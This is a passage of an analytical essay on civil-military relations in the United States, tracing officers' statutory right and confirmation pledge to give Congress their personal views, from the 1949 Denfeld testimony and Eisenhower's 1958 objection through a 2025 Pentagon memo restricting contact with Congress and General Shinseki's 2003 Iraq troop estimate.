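The Strategy Bridge judges the Navy more harshly, arguing that the admirals wanted to make decisions about the Navy's strategy, forces and budget themselves, which amounted to rejecting civilian control. This criticism fits Worth's paper and Crommelin's press conferences much better than it fits Denfeld's testimony. Denfeld gave his opinion in public to a committee with legal authority over the Navy, and the decision stayed with civilians. But he testified after months of leaks and smears, and by then few people outside the Navy could tell his testimony from the rest of the campaign.

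The outbreak of the Korean War in June 1950 helped the Navy's case for carriers, which supplied most of the air support for ground troops early in the war. The war did not settle whether Truman was right to remove Denfeld, because a president may have good reason to replace an adviser he can no longer work with, even one who turns out to be right about ships. But if chiefs expect to lose their jobs for testifying as Denfeld did, Congress will hear less such testimony.

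### Eisenhower's objection

President Dwight Eisenhower, who had commanded the Allied armies in Europe, tried to repeal the clause in 1958. He wanted a stronger defense secretary and combat commands that drew on all the services. In his message to Congress that April, he described service rivalries as "almost unknown in the field". In Washington, they usually surfaced in the services' dealings with Congress and the press, especially in fights over new weapons and money. He accepted that service leaders had to argue "honestly and forcefully to their superiors" for their programs, meaning their superiors in the executive branch.

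The House committee's bill kept the clause that "no provision of this Act shall be so construed as to prevent" a service secretary or a member of the Joint Chiefs from taking recommendations to Congress "on his own initiative" after informing the defense secretary. On May 28, President Eisenhower called this "legalized insubordination" and asked Congress to delete it (Eisenhower 1958, *Statement by the President on the Defense Reorganization Bill*).

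Eisenhower attacked two other parts of the bill in the same statement. One required the defense secretary to direct each service through that service's own civilian secretary, which he called a "legalized bottleneck". The other let a single member of the Joint Chiefs make the transfer of a combat function "major" by disagreeing with it, and Congress would then have had sixty days of session to block the transfer. He called this the "everyone's out of step but me" provision.

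He gave five reasons for deleting the clause on recommendations. He said it invited rivalry among the services, invited insubordination toward the president and the secretary, endorsed disunity and the blocking of modernization, and suggested that Congress was hoping for disobedience. His fifth reason was that it was a bad concept, a bad practice and a bad influence within the Pentagon.

The charge of insubordination is the weakest of these. An officer who first informs the secretary and then makes a recommendation to Congress, as the statute allows, has not defied anyone. Eisenhower partly conceded this by calling it "legalized insubordination." His objection about rivalry was stronger, and he could cite the interservice conflict of 1949 as evidence. A chief who expects more sympathy from Congress has less reason to compromise with the other services or accept a lost argument, even if he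 has to notify the secretary first.

The bill's statement of purpose indicates why Congress wanted to keep the clause. It ruled out "a single Chief of Staff over the armed forces" and a general staff for all the services. Legislators feared a system in which one officer and one secretary spoke for everybody and Congress heard only the agreed position. Eisenhower complained that critics of earlier reforms had predicted that a single principal military adviser would endanger free institutions.

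Congress also had its own experience to draw on. Vinson, who had presided over the 1949 hearings, was again chairman of the House committee, and eight years earlier that committee had condemned the punishment of a witness. It had also seen a defense secretary cancel a congressionally funded ship without consulting the officer who ran the Navy. Because legislators decide how many ships to buy, it is clearly useful for them to hear from an admiral who thinks the secretary's number is wrong.

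The 1958 clause was written on the assumption that the chiefs could already speak to Congress, and it stopped anyone from reading the reorganization as taking that freedom away. Deleting it would have encouraged a secretary to demand the chiefs' silence, but it would not clearly have made it unlawful for them to speak.

Congress kept the clause, and the reorganization became law in August 1958. In 1986 the Goldwater–Nichols Act moved the system much closer to what Eisenhower had wanted by making the Chairman the principal military adviser. The Act still kept the chiefs' right to make recommendations to Congress, as section 151(f), and replaced the roundabout wording with the word "may". The right arguably became more useful to the other chiefs, since their advice to the president now had less standing. Congress amended section 151 five times between 1992 and 2019 without changing subsection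 (f).

### The Pentagon's 2025 rules on contact with Congress

Most of what the military tells Congress is ordinary staff work, and very little of it is formal recommendations from a chief. For example, someone drafting a defense bill calls an officer to ask what a radar costs or what a change in wording would do. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clamps down on military interactions with Congress*, the services and combatant commands used to manage these contacts themselves, and each service had its own legislative team.

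On October 15, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, signed a memo that centralized contact with Congress. The Department of War (2025), as the administration also calls the Defense Department, required approval from its legislative affairs office before any official interaction with members of Congress or state elected officials. Reports, requests for information, informal views and help with drafting also had to go through that office. The memo named the Chairman, the Joint Staff and the combatant commanders among those covered. It warned that unauthorized contacts, "no matter how well-intentioned", could undermine the department's legislative goals.

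The memo did not apply to the department's inspector general or change the general counsel's authority. The comptroller's office remained the main contact for the appropriations committees, in coordination with legislative affairs. The memo also preserved whistleblower protections and any service member's rights "created by statute or executive order" regarding communication with Congress.

Section 151(f) is a right of that kind, so a member of the Joint Chiefs can still make a recommendation to Congress without anyone's approval after informing the secretary. The chief's staff have no such right, and they do most of the talking. A quick answer about a radar also probably doesn't count as a "recommendation". The memo therefore still allows formal recommendations, which are rare, but restricts the everyday contact through which legislators learn what to ask.

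The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, called the memo a "pragmatic step" to make its communication with Congress more accurate and responsive. He said it was an internal review that "does not change how or from whom Congress receives information". According to AJC's *Hegseth changes policy on how Pentagon officials communicate with Congress* (2025), the memo did order a review, due within 90 days, and a second memo on October 17 set up a working group to define the guidance further. But Parnell's statement is hard to reconcile with the approval rule, which took effect immediately.

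Members of both parties objected. Representative George Whitesides, a Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told Breaking Defense that "Congress decides who Congress will talk to". A congressional aide said that staff writing bills sometimes need an answer within minutes. At a hearing for several nominees who had talked of meeting senators in their offices to discuss policy, Senator Angus King, an independent, said the memo would prohibit such meetings. Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, replied that people might have misread the memo and that it "may need to be clarified", according to Defense One's *Senators challenge Hegseth’s bottleneck on communications with Congress* (2025).

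The early practical effect seems to have been small. Two weeks after the memo, The Washington Times (2025) spoke with 13 members of the Senate committee, and members said they had noticed no change in their access. Senator Tim Sheehy, a Republican, compared the rule to a chain of command. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, expected senior officers to take his calls whatever the secretary wanted. Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, was less comfortable and thought it would be harder to get a quick answer. Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral who once worked for the committee, worried mostly about aides, who he thought would have to guess at answers they could no longer get quickly. Senators are probably the wrong people to ask about the effect, since an officer is much more likely to risk trouble to take a senator's call than an aide's.

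Relations have since worsened, though not only because of the memo. In November 2025 Senator Dan Sullivan, a Republican, complained about the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby: "I can't even get a response, and we're on your team" (Hawaii Tribune-Herald, *Republican lawmakers lash out at Pentagon for keeping them in the dark*, 2025). In September 2026 senators of both parties again accused a Pentagon leader of telling them too little, this time about defense strategy (Mascaro and Finley, *Senators from both parties voice criticism about Pentagon briefing*, 2026).

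Congressional travel has also become harder. In March 2026, after the war with Iran began, Hegseth began requiring his approval for any department support of congressional trips to Central Command's region. That fall the department turned Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, away from Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar, where he had planned to meet military leaders. *Former Pentagon officials say Hegseth blocking senators from visiting Gulf bases* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the department also turned Ernst away from a base. Murphy called this part of a deliberate campaign to hide the war's true cost. On such visits, legislators can hear from commanders who have no right under section 151(f) to approach Congress themselves.

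The department does not appear to have withdrawn the October 2025 memo or published the results of its review. On November 16, 2026, White House counsel Will Scharf also told all executive agencies to get permission from his office and the White House legislative affairs office before any employee agrees to testify, according to *White House requires signoff before staffers testify to Congress* (Caputo, 2026). A White House memo cannot repeal a statute, so a chief could still write to a committee after informing the secretary.

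Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 and have promised many investigations. If the administration refuses to let officers talk, Congress has few direct remedies. *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* (Cassidy and Swick, 2026) argues that Congress cannot legally force a disobedient executive to meet its requirements and has to rely on funding, oversight and, as a last resort, impeachment.

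## The confirmation pledge and testimony at hearings

Section 151(f) protects a chief who goes to Congress unprompted, but chiefs rarely do. Legislators usually learn an officer's views by asking at a hearing, and officers answer partly because they promised to during Senate confirmation.

### The promise General Caine made

On April 1, 2025, Dan Caine, then a retired lieutenant general, appeared before the Senate Armed Services Committee as the nominee for Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. President Trump had dismissed the previous Chairman, General CQ Brown, six weeks earlier. Senator Roger Wicker, who chairs the committee, said he was required to ask Caine some standard questions and wanted yes-or-no answers.

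The Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript, *To Consider the Nomination of Lieutenant General John D. Caine, USAF (Retired)* (2026), records eight questions. In the fourth, Wicker asked whether Caine would agree to share his "personal views" if the committee wanted them, "even if your views differ from the Administration". Caine replied, "I do, Senator."

Two of the other questions were about conflicts of interest and whether Caine had acted as if the Senate had already confirmed him, and the rest were about the committee's access to information. Caine agreed to testify on request, to provide records and electronic communications promptly, and to discuss the reasons for any "good faith" delay or denial. He said his staff would meet the committee's deadlines and he would cooperate in providing witnesses and briefers. Finally, Wicker asked whether those witnesses would "be protected from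 reprisal for their testimony or briefings", and Caine said they would.

Caine could not guarantee that last promise. The Chairman has no command authority and cannot stop a president or defense secretary from removing a general whose testimony annoyed them. In writing, Caine had made a narrower promise to ensure that he and his organization protected such people from retaliation.

That written promise was his answer to the last of 293 questions that the Senate Armed Services Committee had sent him in advance. In questions 287 to 293, which all deal with congressional oversight, the committee asks for agreement "without qualification". These questions cover much of what Wicker asked aloud and add a few duties, such as correcting earlier testimony when new information affects its accuracy and replying to individual senators on the committee. None of the seven covers giving personal views,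 which he promised to do only aloud, in response to the committee's spoken questions.

Caine did answer another written question, on how he would give Congress his best military advice while staying out of politics. He said he would "advise the President and Secretary and consult with Congress". This is vaguer than the pledge, because an officer can consult with members of Congress without giving his own views.

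The spoken pledge also has limits. An officer has to give a personal view only when asked, and Wicker's wording covers only questions "before this committee". House committees do not vote on nominations, so they receive no such promise. When Senator John Kennedy asked Caine for "straight talk" about Iran in July 2026, he was sitting on the Appropriations Committee, where the pledge, read literally, did not apply. In practice, officers also give House members their personal views, and a general who was frank with one committee and silent before another would look evasive.

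### Where the question came from

In 1972, a nominee could get through a hearing without making this promise. Admiral Thomas Moorer's first session that June, when he was up for a second term as Chairman, lasted five minutes. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Nomination of Admiral Thomas H. Moorer* (1972), no senator asked him to be candid, though he volunteered that he would "continue to be frank". Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat, said Congress had a constitutional obligation to seek the best professional information, which had to be "intellectually honest" if legislators were to base decisions on it.

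In May 1975, the Senate Armed Services Committee held a twelve-minute hearing on Lieutenant General Louis Wilson's nomination as Marine Corps commandant. Most of the exchanges in the committee's *Nomination of Lt. Gen. Louis H. Wilson, Jr* (1975) were about his career and his Medal of Honor, and nobody asked whether he would tell Congress things the administration might not like.

Senator Strom Thurmond, a Republican, raised an early version of the question in August 1976, though it may not have been the first. General Bernard Rogers, the nominee for Army chief of staff, had described the Army's trouble recruiting enough high school graduates without a draft. Thurmond said he presumed that if the Army could not get the numbers or quality it needed, Rogers would give Congress his frank opinion when asked, "regardless of what the policy of the Defense Department is". Rogers replied, "Title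 10 authorizes me to do that" (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Nomination of Bernard W. Rogers, Fred P. Wacker, Robert N. Smith*, 1976).

Rogers probably had in mind the clause that is now section 151(f). In his answer, he treated candor as something the law allowed him. Thurmond asked his question as one senator's follow-up, not as a committee routine.

By 1980, candor was described in terms closer to a duty. At the hearing recorded in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Nomination of David C. Jones* (1980), General Jones, seeking a second term as Chairman, said in his opening remarks that when Congress asked for his personal views, he had a responsibility to give them candidly, even if they conflicted with official policy. Thurmond then asked whether an officer had a duty to answer such questions "whether he is under oath or not", and Jones said yes. Senator John Tower, a Republican,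 said Congress was "entitled to the unvarnished and unqualified professional judgment of our uniformed personnel". He feared that officers had sometimes held back because they did not want to seem insubordinate.

Two years later Tower chaired the committee, and he made this his first question to the next nominee for Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General John Vessey. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Nomination of John W. Vessey, Jr* (1982) records that he asked whether Vessey would always give his "best professional military judgment" on request, even if it did not fit the policy of the administration "or of this committee". Vessey said that he would.

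Unlike Tower's version, Wicker's 2025 version uses the phrase "personal views", which is broader than military judgment and makes it clearer that the officer is not speaking for anyone else. It also mentions only disagreement with the administration. Tower's extra words were useful because senators have favorite programs too. A general may find it harder to tell a senator that an aircraft built in the senator's state is a waste of money than to contradict a defense secretary.

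### What holds an officer to the pledge

No statute requires an officer to keep the pledge, and breaking it is not in itself a crime. Lying to Congress can be a crime, but an officer does not lie by declining to speculate.

In 1980 the committee's report form recommended confirming Jones "subject to the nominee's commitment to respond to requests to appear and testify". The condition did not cover how frankly he would speak. The Senate also had little means of enforcing it, since senators cannot withdraw their consent after the president has made the appointment.

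The Senate's main leverage over an officer is its vote on the officer's next nomination, and this works best while the nomination is pending. In 1972 Senator Harold Hughes had questions about General John Lavelle, an Air Force commander whose bombing raids on North Vietnam had become a scandal. Hughes missed Moorer's five-minute hearing because of storm damage, so he sent the questions in writing. The committee's chairman, John Stennis, held a special session the next day, because Moorer's term was due to end on July 2 and the Senate was about to recess. Only Stennis and one other senator attended. Moorer explained at length how the rules for the raids worked. He might have done so anyway, but an officer who needs a Senate vote within the week is easier to question than most.

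Jones also had to return to the committee after two years as Chairman. Senator Sam Nunn said he would vote for him again partly because Jones had always testified truthfully.

A Chairman no longer faces that test, because in 2016 Congress introduced a single four-year term, with no second Senate vote midway. Most Chairmen retire from the job, so the committee may have nothing left to withhold from a Chairman by the time he testifies about a war. A service chief or combatant commander who hopes for another post has more reason to worry about the Senate. A Chairman's main reasons to keep the pledge are his reputation and his own view of what he owes Congress.

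### From the cleared statement to the personal view

Other people in the executive branch usually edit an officer's prepared statement before it reaches a committee. The officer's staff drafts it, and the Pentagon checks it for secrets and for consistency with policy. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that assembles the president's budget, then clears it under a standing instruction called Circular A-19. The final statement reflects the administration's position, though it carries the officer's name. Under the White House counsel's memo of November 2026, employees also need permission before agreeing to testify.

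Nobody can clear a witness's answers to questions in advance. In its general instructions, the budget office tells witnesses to answer frankly and completely, but to avoid volunteering personal opinions that conflict with the president's program. A senator who wants an officer's own opinion therefore has to ask for it. An officer following the rules will usually explain the administration's policy, then give a personal view and identify it as such.

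At the 1980 hearing, Nunn asked Jones for his "personal recommendation to this committee" on chemical weapons, which the Soviet Union was producing and the United States was not. Jones said he would put some construction money into a plant for binary weapons, which keep two less dangerous chemicals apart until use. When Nunn asked whether the money was in the budget, Jones said it was not in the 1981 budget, although he had recommended it earlier in the process. From this short exchange, the committee learned his opinion and could infer that he had lost the argument inside the Pentagon, at least for that year.

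By convention, officers keep what they tell the president private. The usual reason is that presidents will consult fewer people if they expect the advice to be repeated at a hearing. If Congress demands to know the advice, the president can claim executive privilege, but officers usually decline to discuss the conversation and senators move on.

Jones's testimony suggests that the convention has never covered all internal advice. He told Jackson that the Joint Chiefs had advised the defense secretary to seek an above-inflation increase in a supplementary budget request, and that the secretary had rejected the advice. Nobody at the hearing seemed to mind the disclosure. Officers are much more guarded about what they said in the Oval Office.

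After President Jimmy Carter canceled the B-1 bomber in 1977, Jones said he still had his reasons for wanting it built and would give them if asked, but would not work "behind the scenes" to reverse the decision. He thought it improper for an officer to tell a senator which question to ask so that the officer could give a useful answer, or for a senator to invite an officer to join an effort to overturn the president's decision. He also thought the Chairman should not go to the committees on his own initiative, a stricter position than the law on the chiefs' recommendations to Congress.

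### Gay service members, 2010

A 1993 law barred gay people from serving openly, under the policy known as "don't ask, don't tell". It was a compromise after a bitter fight between President Bill Clinton and the Joint Chiefs. Kohn (2002), in *The Erosion of Civilian Control of the Military*, writes that Clinton's administration announced its plan to lift the ban "without study or consultation". The chiefs responded by floating rumors of mass resignations and encouraging retired officers to stir up opposition in Congress. By the end, they were negotiating more or less openly with their commander in chief.

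In January 2010 President Obama said he would work with Congress and the military to repeal the law that barred openly gay people from serving. On February 2, Defense Secretary Robert Gates told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the Pentagon would study how to carry out a repeal and report by December. Admiral Mike Mullen, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, then said, speaking only for himself, that allowing gays and lesbians to serve openly "would be the right thing to do". He said he was troubled by a policy that forced people to lie about who they were to serve.

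Mullen's statement was an unusual use of the pledge. He agreed with the president and disagreed with a law Congress had passed, and he gave his view in his opening remarks without waiting for a question. Calling the view personal still mattered because the service chiefs had not agreed with him, so he could not claim to speak for them.

Republican senators were unhappy. John McCain had said in 2006 that he would seriously consider changing the policy if the military's leaders asked for it, but now he wanted to hear from the service chiefs. Senator Jeff Sessions suggested that Mullen had pressured everyone below him by giving his opinion before the study began. Mullen answered that this was about leadership. Sessions had a point, because a colonel who fills in a survey after the country's top officer has called one answer right may well hesitate to choose the other.

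The service chiefs readily gave their views in hearings later that month. General George Casey of the Army said he had serious concerns about a repeal while the Army was fighting two wars. General Norton Schwartz of the Air Force thought it was a bad time to unsettle the force. General James Conway, the Marine commandant, advised keeping the law. In September his nominated successor, General James Amos, told the Senate committee that he did not recommend repeal either. This contradicted the president who had just nominated him, but the Senate confirmed him.

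The Pentagon's study, released at the end of November, found that about 70 percent of the troops who responded expected repeal to have positive, mixed or no effects on their units. Amos told the committee in December that he still opposed repealing the law during the war in Afghanistan. Congress repealed it that month, and Amos then told the Marines to carry out the change.

The chiefs had strong opinions about whether gay troops should serve openly, both in 1993 and in 2010. In 2010 they mostly gave those opinions to the committees that had to vote, and they obeyed when they lost. The pledge deserves only part of the credit, because Gates had also given the chiefs ten months and a study, and Kohn blames the Clinton White House as well as the officers for the 1993 fight.

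### Afghanistan, 2021

The testimony of General Mark Milley and General Kenneth McKenzie in September 2021 was so damaging because President Biden had already given his own account of their advice. In an ABC interview on August 18, George Stephanopoulos said Biden's top military advisers had wanted to keep about 2,500 troops in Afghanistan. "No, they didn't," Biden replied. "It was split." Stephanopoulos then asked whether any military adviser had told him that the situation had been stable and that 2,500 troops could stay. Biden said nobody had said that to him "that I can recall".

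Six weeks later, Milley and McKenzie told the senators that they had favored keeping about 2,500 troops in Afghanistan. McKenzie added that he had expected a full withdrawal to lead to the collapse of the Afghan forces and eventually of the government. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin said the president had received and considered the commanders' input.

Biden's first denial is very hard to reconcile with this testimony, since the Chairman and the regional commander were surely among his top military advisers. His remark that the advice was "split" could still be true if other advisers disagreed with them. His last answer is harder to judge because Stephanopoulos had combined two claims, that 2,500 troops could stay and that the country had been stable. Biden also said only that he could not recall anyone telling him that.

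Jen Psaki, the White House press secretary, defended Biden along these lines after the hearing, saying his top military advisers had agreed that keeping 2,500 troops would have meant escalation. Austin had indeed told the senators that a force of that size would have ended up fighting the Taliban and might have needed reinforcements. This is a serious argument for the withdrawal, but it does little to support his denial, because a general can think that staying is dangerous and still recommend it.

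The witnesses did not consistently keep their advice private. Milley would not disclose his Oval Office conversations about troop levels, but he told the senators that in late August the Joint Chiefs had unanimously advised sticking to the August 31 deadline for leaving. That advice matched what the president did, so disclosing it did the White House no harm. If officers reveal their advice only when the president took it, senators will soon learn that a refusal to answer means he rejected it.

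At Milley's confirmation hearing in July 2019, Senator Angus King asked whether he would be intimidated in the Oval Office, and Milley said, "Absolutely not, by no one, ever," according to Breaking Defense's *Gen. Milley Pledges To Speak Truth To Trump*. Senator Tom Cotton also got him to agree that he would carry out lawful orders even if he thought them "ill-advised". Two years later, Cotton asked Milley why he had not resigned after Biden rejected his advice, even though Milley had done what he told Cotton he would do.

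### The case against the pledge

A legislator who opposes the president can use an officer's honest testimony against him. In June 1980, less than five months before a presidential election, Tower listed several weapons programs that the government had delayed or canceled, including the B-1, and asked Jones whether the country was better or worse off. Jones, whom Carter had just nominated for a second term, said there was no question that it was "worse off today than we would have been" with them. Tower had no further questions. The answer was truthful, and Carter's opponents could easily use it in the campaign.

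A president whose officers have publicly disagreed with him in testimony may consult fewer of them, or choose ones whose personal views will cause no trouble. Officers can also exploit the pledge by arranging for a friendly senator to ask for a view they want to make public. Jones condemned that practice, but an arranged question sounds just like a spontaneous one, and the officer can truthfully say he was keeping his promise.

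Kohn thinks the military's influence in the 1990s went well beyond awkward testimony. He argues that the Clinton administration could not shrink or reorganize the forces because Republican critics would protest loudly whenever readiness for a major war seemed to slip. This gave service chiefs, and sometimes much more junior commanders, the political influence to block any big change. But Kohn also says the administration had decided not to spend political capital on military matters. Much of the pressure he describes came from leaks, retired officers and budget fights, which would have continued even if the Senate had never asked nominees for a pledge.

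Defenders of the pledge reply that Congress cannot do its job without it, because legislators would hear mostly what the White House had cleared. The 2010 hearings are the best evidence. Repeal was Congress's decision, and legislators would have understood the risks poorly if Gates and Mullen had been the only witnesses.

This reply is weaker for the 2021 hearing, because the decision belonged to the president and the troops had already left. Congress was trying to establish how he had made the decision. But Biden had described his generals' advice on television, and they were among the few people who could say whether he had described it correctly. He could also have avoided most of the damage by telling ABC that some of his generals wanted troops to stay and that he had overruled them, which would have made their testimony much less interesting. Carter had no similar option in 1980, since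 he could not have stopped Tower from asking about the bomber.

Closed hearings would help in some cases by letting senators learn what a general thinks of a budget or a war plan without televising the answer, although senators might still leak it. A closed hearing would have been of little use in 2021, because the president had made his claim in public.

The case for the pledge seems stronger than the case against it, especially when Congress has yet to vote. Legislators can't weigh an opinion they never hear, and a president who dislikes the opinion can still answer it with reasons.

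The pledge does much less to keep officers from saying too little. A witness can still call a question hypothetical, as Caine did in July 2026, or say that he has not yet formed a view. Legislators often have to press for an answer. General Eric Shinseki gave his 2003 estimate of the troops needed in Iraq, probably the most famous answer an officer has given under the pledge, only after a senator asked him a second time.

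## General Shinseki's 2003 estimate of troops for Iraq

On February 25, 2003, less than a month before the United States invaded Iraq, the Senate Armed Services Committee questioned the chiefs of the four services about the strain on their forces. All four conceded that their troops were "stressed", but only General Eric Shinseki, the Army chief of staff, made a strong case for more people, according to Government Executive's *Service chiefs say troops 'stressed' by mounting demands* (2003).

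Senator Carl Levin, the committee's senior Democrat, asked Shinseki for "some idea as to the magnitude of the Army's force requirement" for occupying Iraq after a successful war. Shinseki said he would have to rely on the combatant commander, General Tommy Franks of Central Command, for specific numbers. When Levin asked for a range, Shinseki pointed to "what's been mobilized to this point" and said that "something on the order of several hundred thousand soldiers" would probably be required. Lawrence Di Rita, who was an aide to Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld, quotes the exchange in *Eric Shinseki has chance to right a wrong* (2008) and disputes most later interpretations of it.

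To explain his estimate, Shinseki described Iraq as "a piece of geography that's fairly significant", with "ethnic tensions that could lead to other problems", The Independent reported. He added that help from friends and allies would be useful.

Shinseki's estimate was vaguer than its later fame suggests, so judging whether he was right depends on which number is used. *A Huge Postwar Force Seen* (Los Angeles Times, 2003) reported that about 200,000 American troops were then gathering around the Persian Gulf, so his phrase "what's been mobilized" suggests a figure near that. Levin used 200,000 when he spoke to the newspaper after the hearing. Di Rita thinks Shinseki meant 300,000, and says that as many as 400,000 troops were in the pipeline at the time.

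Even the lowest of these numbers alarmed Levin. The Army counted 293,000 soldiers it could deploy abroad, out of 480,000, and an occupation force of 200,000 would have taken about two-thirds of them. Levin said the country could not keep that many troops in Iraq for long, and concluded that it needed the United Nations Security Council's support. He learned this before the war began, when it could still affect what he asked for.

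### The Pentagon's reply

The Pentagon started playing down the estimate that day. One senior defense official, speaking anonymously to the Los Angeles Times, said Shinseki "misspoke". Another, from a different service, called it "probably a good-faith estimate".

The next morning Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, called Thomas White, the civilian secretary of the Army, to complain about Shinseki's estimate. White described the call in a 2004 Frontline interview, *Thomas White*. He remembered answering that Shinseki was an expert, that a senator had asked him a question, and that he had a fundamental responsibility to give his professional opinion.

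On February 27 Wolfowitz took the disagreement to Congress. He departed from his prepared testimony to say that some of the higher predictions, including several hundred thousand American troops, were "wildly off the mark". He did not name Shinseki. The House Budget Committee's *Department of Defense Budget Priorities for Fiscal Year 2004* (2003) records three reasons:

- It was "hard to conceive" that stabilizing Iraq would take more troops than fighting the war and securing the surrender of Saddam Hussein's army.
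- Past experience in Iraq was encouraging. American ground forces had left the north in 1991, and it had stayed reasonably stable without them. Iraq also had no record of the fighting between ethnic militias that kept peacekeepers in Bosnia.
- The United States did not have to supply the whole force. Other countries had offered to help with reconstruction, he expected even France to take a strong interest, and Iraqis could provide much of the manpower.

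Wolfowitz then said his "most fundamental point" was that nobody could predict how many troops would be needed. Saddam might use weapons of mass destruction or wreck the oil fields, and ethnic strife might break out after all.

Rumsfeld said much the same at a press conference that afternoon, when a reporter asked whether Shinseki was wrong. He said the answer to Levin's question was "not knowable", but that several hundred thousand American troops was "far from the mark", according to CNN's transcript, *Press Conference by Defense Secretary, President of Afghanistan, Health & Human Services* (2003). He warned that people who gave single numbers would regret it.

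Most of the unknowns Rumsfeld and Wolfowitz listed would have raised the number of troops required. Someone unsure of the right number can still rule some numbers out, but these unknowns were odd grounds for confidence that the highest estimate was wrong.

Wolfowitz had a better argument against giving any figure in public. He said that official numbers become part of what a government tells the world, and that Iraqis were listening. A large force would reassure them that the Americans would not abandon them, but it would also look like an occupation. The Pentagon could have addressed this by giving legislators a range in a closed session. Instead, Wolfowitz declined to give the committee estimates of the war's cost, although Rumsfeld and the budget director had briefed President George W. Bush on such estimates two days earlier. *Pentagon Contradicts General on Iraq Occupation Force's Size*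 (Schmitt, 2003) reported that Representative James Moran, a Democrat, accused him of "deliberately keeping us in the dark".

Pentagon officials had privately estimated a postwar force of about 100,000 Americans, plus tens of thousands of allied troops. Other estimates in February 2003 were similar. Steven Kosiak, a budget analyst at a Washington research group, expected 150,000 troops to stay for six months and 20,000 to 90,000 over the next five years. Anthony Cordesman, a former Pentagon official, thought the force might fall below 100,000 within a year. Shinseki's estimate was the outlier, but he stood by it. His spokesman said he had been asked a question and had "responded with his best military judgment".

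Wolfowitz's reasons looked weaker over time. White said the Army's leaders, unlike Wolfowitz, had expected an occupation to need more troops than the invasion, because 50 years of stability operations had usually taken more people than the fighting before them. An occupying force has to police towns that an invading force can go around. By late 2006 Iraqis were killing each other in large numbers along sectarian lines.

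France sent no troops, and the expected Iraqi manpower did not arrive either. White said that Wolfowitz ordered the Army to set up a camp in Hungary to train thousands of Iraqi exiles, and that about 60 turned up. The occupation authorities then disbanded the Iraqi army, which might have supplied many more, although Wolfowitz had spoken in February of using Iraqi units once the Americans had removed their Baathist leaders.

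### The arithmetic of an occupation

Shinseki had commanded the peacekeeping force in Bosnia, and White thought he was the only senior leader who had run a stabilization force on the ground. The troop ratio in Bosnia is also a simple check on his estimate. About 50,000 troops policed about 5 million people there, or 10 for every 1,000. The same ratio for Iraq's population of about 26 million gives 260,000 troops.

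Studies of stabilization often use a higher ratio, 20 troops per 1,000 residents, based on hard campaigns such as Britain's in Malaya and Northern Ireland. At that ratio, Iraq would have required 520,000 troops. The United States sent roughly 148,000, or fewer than 6 per 1,000 residents.

| Force | Troops | Per 1,000 Iraqis |
|---|---|---|
| American force the Pentagon expected | 100,000 | 3.8 |
| American force sent in 2003 | 148,000 | 5.7 |
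| American force in the 2007 surge | 165,000 | 6.3 |
| Iraq at the Bosnian ratio | 260,000 | 10 |
| Shinseki's estimate as Di Rita reads it | 300,000 | 11.5 |
| Iraq at the ratio common in stabilization studies | 520,000 | 20 |

By these ratios, someone who thought 100,000 Americans would be enough had to believe that Iraq would be much easier to police than Bosnia, or that other people would make up the difference. Wolfowitz believed both and said so. The ratios also show that Shinseki's off-the-cuff answer was reasonable for a former Bosnia commander.

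They do not show how many Americans Iraq needed. NATO led the Bosnian force, and Americans made up about a third of it. With allied help on that scale, a force of 260,000 would have included fewer than 90,000 Americans, close to the Pentagon's figure. The disagreement was therefore partly about which countries would send troops. Levin saw this at once, so he turned to the Security Council.

The comparison with Bosnia also understates the difficulty of Iraq in one way, since peacekeepers arrived in Bosnia after the warring parties had signed a peace agreement, while the Americans in Iraq would have just overthrown the government.

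Troop needs also varied within Iraq, which a national average doesn't show. The Kurdish north had needed no American ground troops for more than a decade, while parts of Baghdad might have needed far more than 20 per 1,000. What troops accomplish also depends on their orders. White said that when looters stripped Baghdad's public buildings after the city fell, the soldiers there did nothing because they had no clear orders about looting. Another 100,000 soldiers with the same orders might not have intervened either.

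A force of 520,000 was larger than the entire active Army, and 260,000 would have taken nearly every soldier it could deploy, leaving none to relieve them. If the higher ratios were right, the United States could not occupy Iraq safely without a great deal of help. That possibility was worth debating before the invasion, whatever the exact number of troops required.

### The story that Rumsfeld fired him

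The Bush administration did not fire Shinseki or retire him for his answer. Many people believe it fired him, and John Kerry, the Democratic candidate for president, said in a debate in October 2004 that it had retired him.

Army chiefs of staff serve four years. Shinseki held the job from June 1999 to June 11, 2003, and the White House's *Secretary Eric K. Shinseki* dates his retirement from active duty to August 1. Reporters already knew when he would retire when he testified. Government Executive's story on the hearing described him as four months from retiring, and the Los Angeles Times mentioned the next day that he would retire in June. Neither Wolfowitz nor Rumsfeld had yet rebuked him in public.

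The story that Shinseki was forced out over his troop estimate probably survives because of something unpleasant that happened to him before he gave it. In April 2002, newspapers reported that Rumsfeld had already picked General John Keane, the Army's second-ranking officer, to succeed Shinseki. Shinseki still had about 14 months to serve, and the Pentagon now knew who was coming next. SourceWatch's *Talk:Eric Shinseki* quotes a Washington Post story that called it highly unusual to choose a successor so far ahead. *The best from Mad Dog Mattis*, a post, reproduces a 2004 CNN fact-check that cited this timing in calling it inaccurate to say the administration had forced him out over troop levels.

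People disagree about whether the leak was deliberate. *How Donald Rumsfeld Complicated Eric Shinseki's Last Administration Exit* (2014), a hostile opinion piece in Government Executive, says Rumsfeld told a press aide to give the name to The New York Times as a punishment. White thought instead that Rumsfeld had quite properly been drawing up a long-term list of appointments and that somebody leaked it. He did not think Rumsfeld meant to insult Shinseki, but he also thought Rumsfeld did not see why it mattered. White had good reason to think badly of Rumsfeld, which makes his milder account more believable. He added that Shinseki was hurt and that relations between Shinseki and Rumsfeld were not good afterward.

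Shinseki and Rumsfeld had already disagreed over the size of the Army in 2001 and, in 2002, over Crusader, a heavy artillery system that the Army wanted and Rumsfeld canceled. Shinseki's answer to Levin worsened their already bad relationship.

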